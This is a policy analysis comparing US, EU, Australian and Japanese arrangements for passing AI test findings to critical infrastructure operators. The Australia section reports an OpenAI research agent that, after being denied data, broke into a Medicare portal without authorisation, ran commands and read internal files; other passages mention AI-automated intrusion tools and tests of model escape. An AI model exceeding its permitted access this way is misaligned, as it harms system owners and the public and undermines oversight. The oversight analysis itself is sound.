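In most countries, as in Britain, one public body tests AI models and others protect infrastructure. A test result may therefore pass through several organisations before a water company hears of it, and the company may have no duty to act on it.

### The American sector assessments

The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead federal agency, such as the Department of Energy for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required these agencies to assess, within 90 days and then every year, how AI could expose their sectors to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyber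 attacks.

The agencies sent their first assessments to the Department of Homeland Security on time, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found them incomplete when it reviewed them in December 2024. Every assessment listed uses of AI in its sector, but none measured both how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do. The agencies therefore had no sound way to decide which risk to address first. They said 90 days was too short, and the auditors also found gaps in Homeland Security's instructions.

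Homeland Security used the assessments to write voluntary guidelines for operators, which it published in April 2024. The guidelines divide the danger into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or use AI. In November 2024 the department added a voluntary framework that assigns responsibilities to cloud companies, AI developers, operators, public bodies and civil society. Under the framework, a developer should test its model for dangerous capabilities, and a water company using the model should monitor how it performs.

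President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes. The yearly assessments lost their legal basis, and the agencies do not appear to have published any since. The first assessments were poor and the agencies needed to redo them, which the order would have required. The voluntary guidelines and framework did not depend on the order in the same way, and people still recommend the framework.

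### Who does what in Washington now

The clearest link between American AI testers and the agencies that protect infrastructure is the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which the American institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists among the first members CISA, the NSA, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. They develop tests together, assess risks and try to break models' safeguards, and infrastructure is one of the subjects they cover. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

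An engineer from an energy laboratory can tell testers whether a simulated attack on a substation makes sense, which a specialist in language models may not know. TRAINS does not appear to have published any case of an operator changing something because of its work, so outsiders can judge it only by its membership.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also tried to connect AI testing with infrastructure protection. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists building American AI infrastructure as one of the plan's three pillars. Under that pillar, the plan recommended a centre, led by Homeland Security, where infrastructure companies could share warnings about AI threats. The American institute, renamed CAISI the month before, would help. The plan also called for including AI in ordinary incident response. According to ExecutiveGov, the joint practices that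 NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 carry out part of that recommendation. The practices are for developers and offer little help to a hospital attacked by a developer's AI agent.

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on early access to models, established more of the current roles (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

| Body | Role | Power over private companies |
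|---|---|---|
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Tests models by agreement with developers | None |
| NSA | Decides which models are powerful enough for early government access | None under the order |
| CISA | Defends civilian federal systems and helps operators | Its binding directives apply only to federal agencies |
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | None under the order |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on the access threshold, the access scheme and the clearinghouse | None |
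| Sector lead agencies | Work with the operators in each sector | Varies by sector |

The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft asked developers for 90 days of access before release, while the final order asks for up to 30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the government's assessments to build on the tests CAISI already runs.

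One provision requires CISA to make defensive tools, including the most powerful AI models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. That is a sensible priority. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, told Congress that skilled attackers may once have thought such organisations not worth the effort. He argued in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that automation would change this.

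Meserole also wanted the government to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of building new ones. His members prefer voluntary arrangements, so the proposal partly serves the industry's own interest, but operators tend to trust people they already know. A rural water company with two technical staff, though, may not belong to any of those channels.

An American operator's duties depend heavily on its sector. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow cyber security standards, and pipeline companies have been subject to security directives since the Colonial attack. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write an emergency plan, but it sets no minimum standard of cyber security. In 2023 the EPA asked state inspectors to check water systems' cyber security, then withdrew the request after several states sued.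 So if CAISI found that a new model was very good at attacking treatment works, federal officials could do little more than advise most water companies to prepare.

CISA's position has weakened. Geller reported in November that public discussion of the White House's new AI task force had left out CISA, and that experts thought the group could struggle to work with operators without the agency (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds had urged the administration to require AI safety standards and independent tests, including tests of models' ability to escape a test environment (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026).

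### From an AI finding to an American operator

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. It collects reports of software flaws, many of them found by AI, removes duplicates, and passes selected reports to VINCE, an older platform for reporting flaws privately to manufacturers. VINCE is run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose coordination team has done this kind of work since 1988. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that only the first stage, before reports reach VINCE, is new.

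Gold Eagle addresses a problem for software maintainers, who may receive the same report many times if several companies point similar models at the same program. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) says CISA thought the growing number of AI findings required more than VINCE alone. Officials promised repairs "at a speed and scale never seen before". Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts found such promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first.

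The sceptics have the better case on infrastructure. Gold Eagle may get a fix to a water company sooner, but the company still has to wait for a shutdown to install it. Participation is voluntary, and at launch the government had not explained how it would choose priorities or keep submissions confidential. The main legal protections for companies that share cyber information were due to expire on 30 September.

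Real attacks provide the best evidence of how quickly American agencies issue warnings. Criminals and other attackers had been using ARTEX, a tool that automates intrusions with AI, since at least August 2026. The FBI warned about it on 13 November. On 30 November CISA published an alert on ARTEX and several similar tools, saying it had seen them in numerous incidents at public bodies and infrastructure organisations. CISA did not say how many incidents, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

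The FBI's notice came about three months after the first known attacks, although the FBI may not have known about them in August. Most of CISA's advice was familiar, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet. CISA said the tools use the same techniques as before, only faster and against more targets. A water company that had followed older advice would already have been better protected, whichever AI model the attackers had.

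The FBI began a 90-day campaign on the day of CISA's alert, using all 55 of its field offices to advise organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026), the head of the FBI's cyber division said some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Two days later the administration urged infrastructure companies to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes that statement as saying that advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two messages concern different dangers, but together they could leave utility managers unsure how urgently to act.

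In energy, test results have a shorter route to operators because the same department tests AI and works to protect infrastructure. The Department of Energy and Sandia National Laboratories are developing a project called STAISYS to test AI in simulated energy systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. A related project to detect attacks cut the time needed to prepare energy data from about two months to a few hours and located threats with 95% accuracy. These are the department's own figures, and they don't include a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how useful the detector would be.

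### Whether AI should be a sector of its own

In August 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US government designate AI as critical infrastructure. The new sector would cover AI companies, their leading models, and the data centres and chips that run them. CISA would lead on cyber threats.

According to the group's report, many essential services depend on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) also pointed to Iranian drone attacks on Amazon data centres, which show that the danger is physical too. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give AI companies access to security software, threat intelligence and help with incidents, often free of charge.

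Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects leading models to count as critical infrastructure eventually. But he thinks they could fit into an existing sector such as information technology, and he notes that the space and cloud industries have made similar cases for sectors of their own. He also predicts that agencies will fight over authority, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI security.

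Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, a data security company that sells tools for recovering from attacks, wrote in SC Media that the government should act before a catastrophe forces it to. He also worries about a "compliance ceiling", where companies meet the official requirements and stop there. He wants the emphasis to be on recovering quickly after an attack.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would mainly protect AI companies from attackers. It would do much less for a water company whose attacker is using AI. The strongest reason for designation is that hospitals and utilities relying on the same model could fail together, and a lead agency would have good reason to find out which of them depend on which models. CISA already leads the information technology sector, so the government could add the main AI developers to its work there and see whether the dependency data is useful.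 This would avoid most of the argument over a new sector, and officials could still create one later.

### The European Union

The EU puts far more of its system into law. Member states had until October 2024 to write two directives into national law. NIS2 covers cyber security in 18 sectors. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers 11 sectors and deals with other threats to essential services, such as floods, sabotage and dishonest staff. The AI Act adds separate rules for AI systems and for the developers of general-purpose models.

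| Law | Who has to act | Main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Organisations that a state names as critical | Assess and reduce risks other than cyber attacks | First notice within 24 hours |
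| AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users of AI safety components | Manage risks, keep logs, ensure human oversight | Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks and keep models secure | "Without undue delay" |

NIS2 requires states to be able to fine the most important organisations up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the directive, the national response team should reply to a water company's first warning within 24 hours if it can, with advice if the company asks for it. National authorities can also work with the Commission to assess the security of an important supply chain across the whole EU, which would be one way to examine reliance on a single AI company.

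National governments have been slow to pass the necessary laws. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 members for not fully adopting NIS2. Under the resilience directive, states had until July 2026 to name their critical organisations, which then have up to ten months to assess their risks, so some water companies may not finish a first assessment until spring 2027.

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in road traffic, the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or critical digital infrastructure. The requirements for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the requirements begin, unless the maker significantly changes the design, which gives suppliers a reason to sell early.

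It is unclear whether AI that sets chlorine doses would count as a safety component under the Act. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers health, which fits a dosing system. But its introductory text describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't necessary for the service to run, such as water pressure monitors. A supplier could argue that dosing is part of producing drinking water and so doesn't count. It would be odd if that argument won, because a chlorine system can do far more harm than a pressure monitor.

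The incident reporting rules have a similar weakness. The two-day rule for infrastructure applies only to disruptions that are both serious and irreversible. If a faulty AI system cut off a town's water for a day before engineers restored it, the system's supplier could say that the disruption was not irreversible. NIS2 might still require the water company to report the event, but perhaps not to explain that AI had caused it.

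The European Commission's AI Office has the broadest powers over developers of any body in this comparison. The Commission can demand information, test models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. The Office is still building its technical skill, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help, including tests of models' ability to carry out cyber attacks.

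Europe still lacks a clear way to pass warnings from the AI Office to infrastructure operators such as water companies. If the Office found a model that could reliably take over industrial controllers, it could act against the developer at once, but neither the AI Act nor NIS2 appears to require it to warn national cyber agencies so that they can warn operators. Officials could do so informally, within the AI Act's confidentiality rules, but the Commission does not appear to have published a case where they did.

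### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors. Operators of many important assets must run a risk management programme. An operator has 12 hours to report a cyber incident with a significant impact on its service and 72 hours for a lesser one. The Department of Home Affairs enforces the Act, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency, provides technical help. In a serious emergency, the government can order a company to act or have ASD intervene.

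The AI Safety Institute belongs to a different department. The Medicare breach of June 2026 showed that its connection to the cyber agencies was weak.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

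Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and messages the government released in November. The dates below are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June. OpenAI and some reports use 18 June, the date in California at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
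| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform ASD and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
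| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee | 109 |

OpenAI had sent its message to an address where the public reports security flaws, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the problem and take the portal offline. That isn't especially fast, but most of the delay came earlier.

The AI safety institute was the last to hear about the incident. On 19 September someone in the minister's office texted Services Australia's security chief: "Has the agency engaged AI safety institute in this?" He replied that it had not, because his staff had been concentrating on the cyber incident. That was a reasonable first priority, but the institute's specialists could have helped judge whether OpenAI's account of its agent made sense, and nobody had given Services Australia a reason to call them.

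The infrastructure Act would probably have made little difference. It places duties on whoever runs a critical asset, and a statistics portal is unlikely to count as one. OpenAI knew about the breach first and had no duty under the Act to report it.

At the hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before telling anyone, and had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI had introduced immediate notification and was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, which it said was costing more than US$500,000 a day. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information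 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Ministers were considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome such a rule. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 24-hour deadline would have brought the warning about 28 days sooner, but Australia would still have waited 55 days. To shorten the remaining wait, the planned regulator would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they are running. It could do so under the planned duty to protect models during development, if ministers draft that duty broadly enough.

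The government judged the breach low-impact. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the portal was an old system and that the minister responsible had asked officials to move its data to a newer platform. An agent is also likely to find an old public-facing server that nobody is watching closely at a hospital or a water company. Seven weeks before the breach, ASD and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners had published guidance on adopting AI agents carefully, which CISA (2026) announced. Services Australia could have followed all of that guidance and still suffered this breach, because the agent belonged to somebody else.

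### Japan

Japan offers stronger evidence of a link between AI testing and infrastructure protection than Singapore does. Japan set up its AI safety institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that already worked with infrastructure companies. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency regulates critical computer systems and has published advice on securing AI, but the country's AI safety institute is based at a university.

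IPA receives reports of software flaws from the public, and a partner organisation contacts the manufacturers. IPA also trains security staff from power, transport and other companies, partly on model industrial plants. AI testers at IPA therefore have colleagues who know how industrial controllers fail and which companies to call. Australia's institute had neither advantage as of September 2026.

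Unusually, Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 requires designated infrastructure operators, in 15 sectors by 2025, to send the government their plans before they install certain important equipment or hand its maintenance to a contractor. Officials normally have 30 days to examine a plan and can recommend changes or, if necessary, order them. If an AI supplier's product formed part of that equipment, officials could object before anyone depended on it. They would also see when several operators chose the same supplier. The reviews cause delay and do not cover AI that an operator adds to its ordinary office computers. A law passed in May 2025, which comes into force in stages, also requires operators to report cyber breaches.

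The weakness in the Japanese case is that the link between AI testing and infrastructure protection may be mostly formal. The institute has published guides to testing AI but does not appear to have published an example of a test that led to a warning for an operator. Working for the same agency makes cooperation easier, but sometimes colleagues still don't talk to each other.

### How the arrangements compare

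| | Speed of warning | Legal force over operators | Technical knowledge | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About three months from the first known ARTEX attacks to an FBI notice | Strong for the main grid, weak for water | Very strong | Limited, but most leading developers are American |
| EU | Deadlines for operators; no published warning based on an AI Office test | Strong, though some duties have yet to start | Growing, with outside help | Strongest on paper |
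| Australia | Nine days from OpenAI's email to the institute | Strong for listed assets | Small and new institute, experienced cyber agency | Little until a new law passes |
| Japan | No published case | Strong, including checks before installation | AI testing and industrial training in one agency | Indirect, through what operators buy |

The speeds in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the countries. The British warning about Mythos was quicker than anything in the table, though it gave only general advice.

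No country covered here has both the technical knowledge of American testers and the legal powers of European regulators. American testers see unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, but the federal government can't make a typical water company act on the testers' findings. European regulators can compel both the developer and the water company to act, but they may know less about what to require because developers don't have to submit each model for testing before launch.

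The EU's powers would have been the most useful in the Medicare case. Developers of the most capable models must assess their models' serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But a minor intrusion by an unreleased agent might not count as serious, and OpenAI could argue that the rules did not yet apply to a model it had not put on the market. It would be better if Australia's planned regulator explicitly covered internal agents.

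Open-weight models also limit the law's reach, however it is drafted. If a Chinese company publishes one, the Commission can fine the company but can't retrieve the copies. Japan's equipment checks and the American grid standards are more useful against attacks that use those copies than power over developers is, because they make infrastructure harder to attack.

Evidence of results is poor everywhere. When the US government launched Gold Eagle, it published no count of operators the scheme had helped. The EU's most relevant AI duties have not begun, and Japan has no public case to examine. Australia has the best record of what happened, but only because a senator asked for the documents. Governments could fix this fairly cheaply by publishing annual figures for the typical time from an AI finding to a warning reaching operators, and for the share of operators that acted on the warning within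 a month.
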